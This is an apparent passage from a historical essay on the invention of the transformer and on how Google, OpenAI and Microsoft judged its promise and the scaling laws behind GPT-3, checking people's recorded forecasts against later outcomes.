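A recurrent layer processes words one after another, so it needs as many sequential steps as there are words. A self-attention layer needs the same small number of steps however long the text is, so a GPU can process a whole sentence at once in training. For a text of *n* words with *d* numbers per word, the work grows with *n*²*d* in a self-attention layer and *nd*² in a recurrent layer, so self-attention needs less arithmetic when *n* is smaller than *d*. With a 30-word sentence and *d* at 512, it needs about a seventeenth as much.

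On long texts, self-attention needs more computation than a recurrent layer, about four times as much at 2,000 words. Vaswani and colleagues saw this and proposed letting each word attend only to nearby words in very long texts. They also acknowledged that the transformer still writes its output one word at a time, and listed changing that as a goal.

### How the idea became a paper

Jakob Uszkoreit, who wrote the blog post, worked on a Google team that was trying to answer questions directly on the search page. He said in 2024 that he began thinking about self-attention around 2014. He suspected that it could replace recurrent networks entirely and be both faster and better. Colleagues were skeptical, and so was his father, a well-known computational linguist.

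Uszkoreit persuaded a few colleagues to test the idea on very short pieces of text, and they published a paper in 2016. The method worked, and his collaborators used it in Google's search engine and later in advertising, but none of them wanted to take the research further. He and his collaborators had seen the same results, so access to unpublished data can't explain why he expected more from self-attention than they did. This account rests on his own memory, but the 2016 paper shows that he was working on the idea well before it was famous.

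Over lunch in 2016 he suggested self-attention to Illia Polosukhin, another Google researcher, who needed a way to produce answers in milliseconds. Ashish Vaswani, of the Google Brain research group, joined them, and the three wrote a design document titled *Transformers: Iterative Self-Attention and Processing for Various Tasks*. Niki Parmar and Llion Jones joined later. Łukasz Kaiser and his intern, Aidan Gomez, had been working on a related problem and agreed to merge the two projects.

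Uszkoreit recalled that their first version drew level with LSTM networks but "wasn't better". Then Shazeer, who already found recurrent networks irritating, overheard some of the team talking and decided to help. He wrote his own version of the code, and the results improved sharply. According to Today in the Markets' *Transformers*, a copy of a 2023 Financial Times feature, he had overheard Uszkoreit and Vaswani, but Shazeer himself later said it was Vaswani and Parmar.

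A footnote to the paper credits Shazeer with the division by √*d*ₖ, the multiple heads and the position signal. The team found much of the rest by trial and error. Jones said at a 2024 NVIDIA panel that they had begun removing parts of the model to see how much worse it got, and that "to our surprise it started getting better". A conference reviewer who rebuilt the model found that a simple training method that worked for LSTMs seemed to fail with the transformer, so anyone who had tried the right idea with the wrong settings could have concluded that it didn't work.

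Uszkoreit was right about what self-attention could do, but in 2014 neither he nor anyone else could have known that it would take a particular set of engineering tricks. Nobody seems to have predicted when it would succeed. The team's model was about as good as the older designs at the start of 2017 and well ahead of them by May, largely because a skilled engineer happened to walk past and joined the team.

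### What the paper reported

The team tested the transformer on translation. They measured quality with BLEU, a score that rises as a program's translation shares more wording with human ones. They estimated the computation used in training by multiplying the number of GPUs, the training time and the speed of each GPU. The smaller of their two models trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs, each doing about 9.5 trillion operations per second, for a total of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The larger model trained for three and a half days.

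The table gives scores for the transformer and two earlier systems, ConvS2S and Google's recurrent GNMT. An ensemble is a group of separately trained models that translate together. It usually gives better results than a single model but takes several times as much computation.

| System | BLEU, English to German | BLEU, English to French | Training cost, German (10¹⁸ operations) | Training cost, French (10¹⁸ operations) |
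|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, single model | 24.6 | 39.92 | 23 | 140 |
| GNMT, ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 180 | 1,100 |
| ConvS2S, single model | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 | 150 |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 77 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, small | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |

The transformer's strongest result was on German, where a single large model beat the best earlier ensemble by two points. The small model also beat every earlier system, using about a third of the training compute of the one that needed least. On French, the small model did worse than every earlier system in the comparison, and the large one beat the best of them by half a point.

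Vaswani and colleagues described these results as coming "at a fraction of the training cost", but this was not true of every comparison. On English-to-German translation, the large transformer took as much computation to train as a single GNMT model and more than twice as much as a single ConvS2S model, though much less than the ensembles, which were closest to it in quality. On English-to-French, it took less than a quarter as much as any earlier single model.

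The scores also depend on the version of the paper. The French score is 41.8 in the paper's summary but 41.0 in its main text. In the conference proceedings, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) reported 27.5 for German and 41.1 for French. The reviewers probably saw figures close to these lower ones, since one of them credited the paper with a gain of about one point. Parmar remembers that the scores kept improving and that the French one came in about five minutes before the team submitted the paper.

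The team also tried the transformer on parsing, the task of splitting a sentence into its grammatical parts. With almost no adjustment, it beat most earlier parsers, including specialised ones, and Vaswani and colleagues wrote that it "performs surprisingly well". They wrote this before they knew how the field would use the design, so it is small but valuable evidence of their surprise at how far the design carried over.

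### What people close to the work expected

Jones first heard about self-attention from Mat Kelcey, a colleague at Google, but Kelcey doubted the project and later told him, "I'm not sure that's going to work". In 2024 Kelcey called this "basically the biggest incorrect prediction of my life". His account is easier to trust than most because he is admitting a mistake. His doubt was reasonable if he expressed it while the model was only matching LSTMs.

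In the paper's closing paragraph, the team looked beyond translation. They said they were "excited about the future of attention-based models" and planned to extend the transformer to other kinds of input and output, such as images, audio and video. Uszkoreit recalled that they had obsessed over one of these statements because they understood that the work might be a big deal. By the end of August, he reported on Google's blog that they had started applying the design to images and video.

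These plans turned out well, and transformers now generate images and recognise speech. But a plan to try something shows only that its authors think it might work, and researchers often end a paper by listing what they would like to do next. Vaswani later took an interest in music and, according to Today in the Markets, was amazed that a transformer could write classical piano pieces as well as the best models of the time. He would not have been amazed if he had confidently expected the design to work for any kind of data.

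The closing paragraph also leaves out most of what later made the transformer famous, including conversation, writing long texts, and training one very large model for many purposes. The paper does report that "as expected, bigger models are better", but widening the standard model from 65 million parameters to 168 million raised its score on a test set only from 25.8 to 26.0. Other researchers later relied on the effect of size to build GPT-3, but the 2017 paper covers it in half a sentence. Parmar said that she recognised how well transformers learned from more data, and found that they could write long, Wikipedia-like articles, but the articles came after publication, so by then she was reporting results rather than predicting them.

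The clearest written forecast of the paper's importance came from an outsider. NeurIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, published three anonymous reviews. One reviewer predicted "significant impact on the field of NLP [natural language processing] almost instantly". Another liked the paper but asked for clearer definitions and statistical tests. The third wrote a few mild sentences and hoped for a more in-depth version. Parmar remembered the three reviews as extremely positive, positive and "This is OK".

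The enthusiastic reviewer had good evidence for the forecast. They had rebuilt the model, and wrote that the paper was already the talk of the community and that many people were trying to reproduce the results. The forecast came true quickly. On 6 December 2017 the authors presented their poster to a crowd that was still there when the four-hour session ended, and security had to ask them to leave. Harvard NLP's *The Annotated Transformer* (April 2018) noted that the design had been on many people's minds and offered a new approach to many other language tasks. But the reviewer had forecast only the paper's effect on one research field.

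### What they remember expecting

The boldest claims of foresight come from later interviews. In 2024 Vaswani recalled lying on an office couch one night while the team was writing the paper, and telling Gomez that their work would go beyond translation. "I had a strong hunch we were onto something more general", he said. In *Was Linguistic AI Created by Accident*, the journalist Stephen Marche describes what seems to be the same conversation. In his account, Vaswani said the work would be "a huge deal", and Gomez replied, "It's just machine translation".

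Both accounts appeared about seven years after the event, so neither is strong evidence of exactly what Vaswani said. Gomez's reply is more believable than Vaswani's hunch because it does Gomez no credit. But it is hard to reconcile with his statement to the NVIDIA panel that the aim of building a model for every kind of data "was there on day zero", though he joined well after that, as an intern. The title of the design document includes "various tasks", so the founders probably had a broad aim from the start. But they could have had that aim without expecting to achieve it, and one member of the team seems to have thought, weeks before the deadline, that they were writing an ordinary translation paper.

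Shazeer expected more from the transformer than anyone else did. Kaiser recalls that, at about the time of publication, Shazeer proposed to Google's executives that the company drop its entire search index and train one huge transformer instead. Kaiser, who had helped build the transformer, thought this was ridiculous. His account is better evidence of Shazeer's early confidence than Shazeer's word alone would be. Even within a team of eight who had all seen the same unpublished results, people disagreed about how much those results mattered.

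Shazeer did not foresee everything, though. Some time after GPT-3 came out in 2020, he told The Batch that he had been "very pleasantly surprised by transfer learning for transformers, which really kicked off with BERT". He said this before ChatGPT's success gave people a reason to exaggerate their foresight. Transfer learning means training a model on a general task and adapting it to others with relatively little further training. BERT, which Google released in 2018, was a transformer trained on a large body of ordinary text, and developers could adapt it to tasks such as answering questions. The 2017 team had trained a separate version of its model for each language pair.

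The transformer mattered outside translation in large part because transfer learning made it worth spending heavily on a single model. Shazeer had apparently expected a transformer to do great things with language at a large scale, but had underestimated how cheaply people could reuse one for other tasks. The team foresaw the transformer's capabilities well but its significance only in part. They expected self-attention to beat recurrent networks and thought it might work on other kinds of data, but most of them seem to have been much less sure how much this would change. "Attention Is All You Need" includes plans to extend the design to new kinds of data, but no hint of a new kind of product.

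The transformer team foresaw the paper's reception least well. According to NBC Connecticut, Uszkoreit wanted in 2017 to speed up the training of neural networks. He told Ars Technica (2024) that the team had high hopes but had not quite anticipated the transformer's role in products such as ChatGPT. Vaswani, whose hunch was among the strongest, has called ChatGPT a "black swan event", meaning a rare event with a huge effect that hardly anyone sees coming.

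The authors also had little reason to expect their design to last so long. freeCodeCamp's *The Paper That Created Modern AI* describes modern AI models as still relying on the 2017 architecture. As far as outsiders can tell, this remains broadly true of the strongest models of 2026, although their developers publish few details and have changed many of the parts. Gomez told the 2024 panel that he thought the world needed something better than the transformer, and that he believed his co-authors hoped for a successor too.

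## Who acted on the transformer, 2017 to 2019

Google's researchers put the transformer paper online on 12 June 2017. Any laboratory could build a transformer from then on, so access to private results explains little of what followed. OpenAI and Google had both trained transformer language models by the end of 2018, and Microsoft paid \$1 billion in 2019 to catch up. Two lawsuits have since made public some of the emails in which these companies' leaders explained what they expected.

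### Three language models

OpenAI began working on the transformer soon after the paper appeared. Ilya Sutskever, who had known the transformer team at Google before he became OpenAI's research chief, suggested that his colleague Alec Radford work on it. Radford was already interested in prediction. In April 2017 he and others had published a recurrent network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found that one number inside it tracked whether a review was favourable.

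His work led to GPT-1 in June 2018. It used only the half of the transformer that writes text, not the half that reads a source sentence. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it a little further for each of several tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. It beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tests, although most of its training was not specific to any of them.

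Google's BERT followed in October and used the half of the transformer that reads. With the sentence "The river burst its banks after the storm", GPT-1 would be trained to predict "banks" from "The river burst its", while BERT would also be given "after the storm". The extra context helps with understanding, and BERT overtook GPT-1 on comprehension tests. But a model trained to fill gaps is poorly suited to writing a text from start to finish.

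| Model | Company and date | Parameters | Main training task | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI, June 2018 | 117 million | Predict the next word | About 7,000 books |
| BERT (large version) | Google, October 2018 | 340 million | Fill in hidden words | Wikipedia and books |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, February 2019 | 1.5 billion | Predict the next word | 8 million web pages |

GPT-2 had nearly the same design as GPT-1 and about thirteen times as many parameters. OpenAI did not train it for specific tasks such as summarization, but it wrote a rough summary when given an article followed by "TL;DR:", because people on the web use that abbreviation before summaries. It did poorly on most such tasks, but it could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI at first released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released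 the full model in November 2019, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's first step was GPT-1, which it trained for a month on eight GPUs. The company had 600 GPUs in July 2017, according to an email that OpenAI (2024) later published, so the model used little more than 1% of them. Such a small commitment shows only that someone thought the idea was worth trying.

### Did anyone at Google realise?

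Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a journalist in 2023 that "I don't think anyone at Google realized what it meant." Jakob Uszkoreit, who had proposed self-attention, gave a different account a year later. He said it had been "pretty evident" to the team that transformers could do remarkable things, and that Google could have had GPT-3, or even its successor GPT-3.5, "probably in 2019, maybe 2020". He was puzzled that the company did nothing with what it had seen. Both men were speaking from memory, and each gave an account that flattered his own group.

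Altman is wrong if he meant that literally nobody at Google understood. Noam Shazeer had proposed replacing the search index, a vast list of which pages contain which words, with one huge transformer that would store the information in its parameters and answer questions directly. Even his co-author Łukasz Kaiser found the idea ridiculous, and he had good reason to, because the team's largest model had about 200 million parameters and could translate a sentence. Shazeer was right that such systems would answer questions directly, but it took more than five years for chatbots to do it well, and many of them now use a search index to look things up.

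Google's leaders were less interested. Members of the transformer team recalled that their bosses had seldom asked for updates. The company filed patents on the work as a routine defence, not because it expected anything special. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2023 that releasing a product like ChatGPT first might not have worked out as well for Google, which could do more once people had seen how the technology worked. He was explaining a delay after the fact, so his remark is weak evidence of what he thought in 2018.

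But Google did use the transformer in its existing products, starting with its translation service in 2018 and adding BERT to search in 2019. The best dated evidence is an email of 12 June 2019, in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told his bosses that Google Search had just gained 10 percentage points on one of the question-answering measures Microsoft tracked. He credited "BERT-like models". Google announced the improvement four months later. Scott also called the auto-complete in Gmail "scarily good". The email is in *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an exhibit from the US antitrust case against Google.

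Arithmetic gives a rough check on Uszkoreit's claim about GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. In July 2017, Sutskever, who worked at a rival company, guessed that the Google Brain research group had around 100,000 GPUs. If Google had used a tenth of them, each working at a third of the speed that Vaswani and colleagues assumed for their own GPUs, the training would have taken a little under four months. Getting thousands of chips to train one model is a hard engineering problem, but Google was better placed than anyone to solve it. In October 2019 it published T5, a transformer with 11 billion parameters, about seven times as many as GPT-2 and a sixteenth as many as GPT-3.

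So Google could probably have built something like GPT-3 by 2020 if its leaders had wanted to pay for it. His suggestion about GPT-3.5 is harder to believe, because that model also depended on training with human feedback, which OpenAI first tried on language models in 2019. Google had less reason than OpenAI to want a model that generated text, because its main business was working out what people meant by a search, and BERT was good at that.

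The authors' careers suggest the same thing. Someone who was sure in 2017 that the transformer would be worth billions could have left Google to build a company on it. Illia Polosukhin did leave that year, but his company ended up building a blockchain. Aidan Gomez co-founded the language-model company Cohere in 2019, and Shazeer stayed at Google until October 2021. They may have wanted to keep access to Google's chips, but most of them don't seem to have been in a hurry to leave.

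### What OpenAI's leaders were betting on

Altman's remark implies that OpenAI realised what the paper meant, but the emails its leaders wrote at the time give a different impression. OpenAI published them during a lawsuit by Elon Musk, its co-founder and early funder, who accused it of betraying its non-profit mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI chose the emails to show that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company, and it had no obvious reason to favour those with accurate forecasts. That makes them a better sample than most, although OpenAI blacked out some passages.

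In February 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI was "doing pretty badly with language right now" and that the field lacked key ideas. He thought big computer clusters were worth having but mattered less than talented people. By 12 June 2017, the day the transformer paper came out, he had changed his mind about clusters and told Musk that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly". The change seems to have come from OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2, in which its programs improved as it gave them more compute.

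In the same update he described self-play, AlphaGo's method of improving by playing against itself, as a key path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most tasks. A month later he sent Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, a longer note with forecasts for the next three years. The table gives scores for these forecasts and for his shorter-range predictions from the two emails.

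| Sutskever's forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI solves one-on-one Dota 2 | July 2017 | Its program beat the best players on 11 August, about a month late |
| OpenAI "completely" solves adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network | End of August 2017 | Wrong, and still unsolved |
| A robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, spins a pen or rotates a pair of balls | December 2017 | Wrong. OpenAI showed a hand solving the cube in October 2019, but it failed on most hard scrambles |
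| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Wrong, and still unsolved |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Wrong. AI began to settle open problems some years later |
| AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | Wrong. DeepMind's AlphaCode was about level with the median contestant in 2022, and the best systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025 |
| Convincing chatbots, though none that passes the Turing test (in which a judge can't tell a program from a person) | July 2020 | Partly right. GPT-3 could hold a short, plausible conversation, but it wasn't built as a chatbot |
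| Deep-learning hardware becomes ten times faster every year | 2021 to 2022 | Wrong. NVIDIA's leading chip became about 2.5 times faster between 2017 and 2020 |

Sutskever was writing to ask a funder for more chips, so he had a reason to sound confident. Even so, he predicted timing poorly. He predicted capabilities better, since programs did eventually win contests and prove theorems, though years later than he said. His forecast about chatbots, which he listed last and hedged, came closest on timing.

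He was also wrong about the route. He wrote in the July note that, with the right algorithm, overnight experiments would have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" in as little as four years. He thought researchers would find that algorithm by spending two to four more years on programs that compete with one another in a simulated world. That put AGI between 2023 and 2025 at the earliest, and those years passed without general agreement that anyone had built it. He also thought the hardware would cost less than \$10 billion. According to GeekWire, a Microsoft executive said at the trial that the company's spending related to OpenAI had passed \$100 billion by June 2026, though not all of that went on hardware.

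The published part of the July note contains nothing about the transformer, which was a month old, and language comes up only in the forecast about chatbots. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had a "credible path" to AGI through self-play, and he listed ten systems and results as the outstanding work of the past five years. The list included AlphaZero, OpenAI's own Dota program and a Facebook translation system, but not the transformer, which was by then seven months old. Brockman praised other work from Google, so he had no clear motive for leaving it out. OpenAI published GPT-1 less than five months later.

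Language had risen only slightly among OpenAI's priorities by 17 December 2018, when Altman sent Musk an update. He wrote about Dota and robot hands first, then reported "fast progress on language". He hoped that in 2019 OpenAI would produce short stories and "a good dialogue bot". The dialogue bot took almost four years, but OpenAI unveiled GPT-2 within two months, with samples of the stories it could write, so he may well have seen early results.

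In 2017, OpenAI's leaders foresaw the transformer's significance no better than Google's did. They let one researcher try it with few resources while most of the company's effort went into games and robots, and they moved resources to his work when his results were good. Sutskever deserves credit for his suggestion to Radford, but his emails show that he expected the big breakthrough to come from somewhere else.

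### Musk's zero per cent

Musk had resigned as OpenAI's co-chair in February 2018 but still received updates, so his inside knowledge was second-hand. On 26 December, nine days after Altman's email, he wrote that OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%", unless there was "a dramatic change in execution and resources". He said that raising several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

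In March 2019, OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take money from investors but capped their returns. Microsoft invested \$1 billion in July. Its 2016 deal with OpenAI had been for \$50 million of computing over three years, according to court filings reported by the technology news site GeekWire, so the new investment was twenty times as large. Musk's condition was vague, but these changes probably met it. His 0% forecast applied only if the condition was not met, so nobody can tell whether the forecast was right.

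Musk's demand for billions per year immediately was more exact, and it was wrong. Microsoft invested \$1 billion in 2019 and up to \$2 billion more in 2021, or less than \$1 billion a year before its next investment in January 2023. By then OpenAI had released GPT-3 and ChatGPT and was plainly relevant. Musk was right that AI would eventually need that much money. In his 2016 exchange with Sutskever he had said it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them, a rule that tends to make people dismiss the smaller side's chances. He had also wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla, and a hopeless outlook for OpenAI on its own supported the case for a merger.

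In OpenAI's later account, its leaders agreed with him about the cost. The company wrote in an earlier post on the dispute that they realised in early 2017 that they needed "billions of dollars per year". In a July 2017 note, Sutskever asked for 5,000 GPUs, at a cost of at most \$12 million plus \$5–6 million to run them for a year. He also expected spending to grow exponentially, so the two can be reconciled, but the company was thinking on a considerably smaller scale at the time than its later account suggests.

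### Microsoft changes its mind

Microsoft's executives could have backed OpenAI much earlier. In August 2017 Altman asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for the computing power to beat professional teams at Dota 2, and predicted that doing so would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". GeekWire reports that Jason Zander, a cloud executive, said the cost made the deal a "non-starter". OpenAI took the project to Google's cloud. Its program beat the world champions in 2019, but few people would now rank that above GPT-2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

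Microsoft executives expressed doubts about OpenAI in an email thread from August 2017 to January 2018, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). Harry Shum, the head of AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". Scott was also "highly skeptical" of one, as quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Their skepticism was reasonable given the evidence they had, since Altman was offering them a program that played a video game, and AGI was not imminent. But they did not know what Radford was working on, and Altman does not seem to have thought it worth using in his pitch.

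Eighteen months later Scott wrote the email about Google Search. In it he admitted that he had been highly dismissive when the leading laboratories were competing over "the most impressive game-playing stunt", and wrote, "That was a mistake." This is unusually good evidence because he admitted the error in a private message, and his emails from 2018 confirm that he had been dismissive.

Scott changed his mind when the same laboratories began using the computing systems they had built for games to work on language. Microsoft tried to copy BERT and needed about six months to train the large version, even though Google had published the design. Google's training run had taken four days on 64 of its chips. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in large-scale machine learning. Like the conference reviewer who had rebuilt the transformer in 2017, he understood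 how much a published result mattered after an attempt to reproduce it. Confino (2024) reported in Fortune that Scott's email ran to four pages. The court blacked out most of them, so the public can't read what he thought of OpenAI's models.

Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, to explain why he wanted the deal. That month Scott and Hood asked the board for \$1 billion. In the memo, which GeekWire quoted from a trial exhibit, Scott warned that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and that building its own programme would be slow and risky. He also wanted a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what its cloud needed to do. Nadella later testified that he and Scott had judged OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models more promising than the alternatives. That may be true, but the public parts of the 2019 documents support it only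 indirectly, since Scott's arguments there are about catching up with a rival.

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, opposed the deal and wanted the company to develop its own AI. Hood noted that OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was higher than the value of 90% of public companies, so it barely limited them. With a potential return that large, Microsoft did not need to think success was likely to justify investing. Hood also expected Microsoft to make more from selling computing to OpenAI than from the capped return.

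Within six months of the deal the two companies had built a supercomputer, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3.

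## Scaling laws and GPT-3, 2017 to 2022

OpenAI's first use of Microsoft's supercomputer was to train GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2. Its researchers could partly predict the outcome because they had measured how a language model's errors shrink as it grows. They published the formula in January 2020, four months before they described GPT-3, so outsiders can compare the forecast with the result. The formula was a good guide to how accurately GPT-3 would predict text, but nobody seems to have published a forecast of what that accuracy would enable it to do.

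### Baidu's learning curves

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu made the first broad measurements of how much a network improves with more training data. They used six network designs from translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They cut each training set into random pieces of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, searched for the network size that suited each piece, and tested every network on the same held-out examples. The work took roughly 50 years of GPU time.

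In all four fields the error followed a power law, error = *αm*^*β*, where *m* is the number of training examples and *β* is negative. Under a power law, each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. Earlier theory had mostly put *β* at −0.5 or −1. At −0.5, four times as much data would halve the error. Hestness and colleagues measured exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. For German-to-English translation *β* was −0.128, so doubling the data cut the error by about 8%, and halving the error would have taken about 225 times as much data.

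Better network designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues therefore recommended more data and compute as a less risky route to progress than new designs, which they wrote often depend on "unreliable epiphany". They also expected every curve to flatten eventually, because some errors are unavoidable when the input is ambiguous.

This was public in December 2017. Hestness and colleagues cited a 2001 experiment on text that had already seemed to show the same pattern.

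### Amodei's memo

They also cited a 2016 speech-recognition paper led by Dario Amodei, who had joined Baidu in November 2014 and later moved to Google and then OpenAI. His team had trained a network of 68 million parameters on different amounts of speech, and its errors also fell along a power law as the amount of speech increased. Amodei told Big Technology in 2025 that the experience had a big impact on him "because I saw these very smooth trends". His recollection is believable because he had published the trends in the 2016 paper.

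The evidence for what he concluded from them is weaker. In an interview with the podcaster Patel (2026), *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that he still held the hypothesis he had set out in 2017 in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The argument was that clever methods matter very little and that only a few things do. He thought he had listed seven:

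1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality and breadth of the data
4. the length of training
5. a training goal that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or winning a game
6. and 7. technical measures that keep the numbers inside the network stable

Amodei doesn't appear to have published the document, so outsiders know it only from his descriptions. Its date is uncertain. He told Patel that he wrote it in 2017, but also that GPT-1, which was released in June 2018, "had just come out". He placed it a couple of years before *The Bitter Lesson*, a March 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, which fits 2017 better. The date matters because GPT-1 was evidence that training on more text improves results.

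As Amodei describes it, the hypothesis is also hard to refute, because the factors it lists include data quality and the choice of training goal, which leaves room to explain most failures. OpenAI's robot hand used a great deal of compute and still struggled with the Rubik's cube, but a defender could say that its training data was too narrow. Amodei told Patel that he hadn't seen much that conflicted with the hypothesis.

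He recalled having doubts when he first saw scaling in language models in 2019, saying, "I wasn't sure. This was a 50/50 thing." Hindsight bias would tend to make him remember more confidence, so this recollection deserves more trust than the memo does. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he described his group at OpenAI as among the first to recognise the scaling laws in 2019 and 2020. That is fair if he meant transformer language models, but his former colleagues had published the general pattern in 2017.

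### The laws of January 2020

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) extended the Baidu team's work on older designs to transformers. Jared Kaplan was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who worked with OpenAI, and Amodei was among his co-authors. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and their text had about 1.4 tokens per word.

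Researchers measured each model by its average loss over a large test text. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token was −ln *p*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30, and one that always gave it one in two would have a loss of 0.69. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero.

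The loss fell along three power laws:

| What limits the model | Fitted law | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | *L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076 | Loss falls by 5% |
| Training text, *D* tokens | *L* = (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095 | Loss falls by 6% |
| Compute, *C* petaflop-days | *L* = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050 | Loss falls by 3% |

A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each law, whether for parameters, text or compute, applies only when the other two quantities are plentiful, since extra parameters do little for a model with too little text to train on. The gains are small, but they continued across eight orders of magnitude of compute. Design details such as the ratio of a model's width to its depth mattered much less, and a fortyfold change in that ratio changed the loss only slightly.

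Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curves bending at the upper end, though they accepted that the loss must flatten before it reaches zero, because nobody can guess the next word of a text every time. Later formulas therefore often add a constant, a floor below which the loss can't fall. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes such a floor and treats any scaling law as a local fit to the data rather than a universal theorem. On that view, a forecast far outside the measured range is risky. Kaplan and colleagues made such a forecast when they wrote that they expected that "larger language models will perform better".

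### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2's 1.5 billion. By the first law, this increase should multiply the loss by 117^(−0.076), or about 0.70. The law gives a loss of (8.8 × 10¹³ / (1.5 × 10⁹))^0.076 = 2.30 for GPT-2 and 1.60 for GPT-3. The geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the right token should therefore rise from about 10% to about 20%.

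This calculation assumes that the law holds for models a hundred times larger than any Kaplan and colleagues had tested, that the floor is too low to matter, and that both models are tested on the same text. It also ignores the parameters in the tables that turn tokens into vectors, which make up less than 1% of GPT-3. Its most clearly false assumption is that the larger model has all the text it can use. By Kaplan and colleagues' own rule, the training text should grow as *N*^0.74 to avoid a penalty, so GPT-3 needed about 34 times as much as the smaller model. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3, the training text grew only from 40 to 570 gigabytes, or about 14 times.

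Kaplan and colleagues had a second formula for cases like this, in which both size and text are limited:

*L* = [(8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.8 + 5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*]^0.095

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also estimates that training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations correspond to about 300 billion tokens. The first term in the loss formula is then 145 and the second is 180, which gives a loss of 325^0.095, or 1.73. The compute law gives 1.76.

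*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3 and seven smaller models of the same design, the smallest with 125 million parameters. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, gave the paper's fitted curve in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he began in 2020. The curve is *L* = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048), where *L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute in petaflop-days. At GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop-days, it gives a loss of 1.73. Kaplan and colleagues' earlier law, written the same way, is 2.66 × *C*^(−0.050). The closeness of the match is partly luck, because the two teams did not test on the same text. But the forecast was good, and since the formula was public, people outside the labs could have made it too.

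Branwen overstated the improvement. He took GPT-2's loss as 3.3 and concluded that GPT-3, with a loss of 1.73, had halved it. He seems to have mixed two units, because 3.3 is in base-2 logarithms and 1.73 is in natural logarithms. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss is 2.30, exactly what the parameter law gives, so the loss fell by about 25%.

OpenAI later repeated the exercise for GPT-4, adding a constant to the formula as a floor on the loss. It fitted the curve *aC*^*b* + *c* to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the final loss was very close to the prediction. OpenAI said it made the prediction shortly after training started, without using partial results. It announced the prediction only after it had succeeded and might not have mentioned a failure, but the accuracy is still impressive.

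### What OpenAI kept to itself

MIT Technology Review reported in February 2020 that OpenAI had kept its scaling results private for about six months because it saw them as a competitive advantage. The report relies on interviews with insiders, but it was published at the time and is consistent with Amodei's later statement that he first saw the scaling in 2019.

If the report is right, an OpenAI employee who said in autumn 2019 that bigger language models would have a lower loss was describing a private result, at least for models up to GPT-2's size. The statement was a forecast only for much larger models. Keeping the result private gave OpenAI a head start of months on one specific formula, but Baidu had published the broader lesson two years earlier.

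Unlike most other laboratories, OpenAI acted on it. According to Big Technology's profile, the company gave the GPT-3 project, which Amodei led, 50 to 60% of all its compute. GPT-1 had needed little more than 1% of the GPUs OpenAI had in 2017. The share of compute is stronger evidence of confidence than the money, because a laboratory that gives one project that much has to shrink or delay everything else. Branwen cites an estimate of only about \$5 million for the final training run. The 50 to 60% figure may be imprecise, since the profile was published five years later.

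Branwen's essay quotes Ilya Sutskever as saying in the summer of 2019, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." He had bet on self-play in 2017, so he had changed his mind at least about the approach. Greg Brockman said of the Dota project, "We just kept waiting for the magic to run out," which suggests he was not sure that scaling would keep working.

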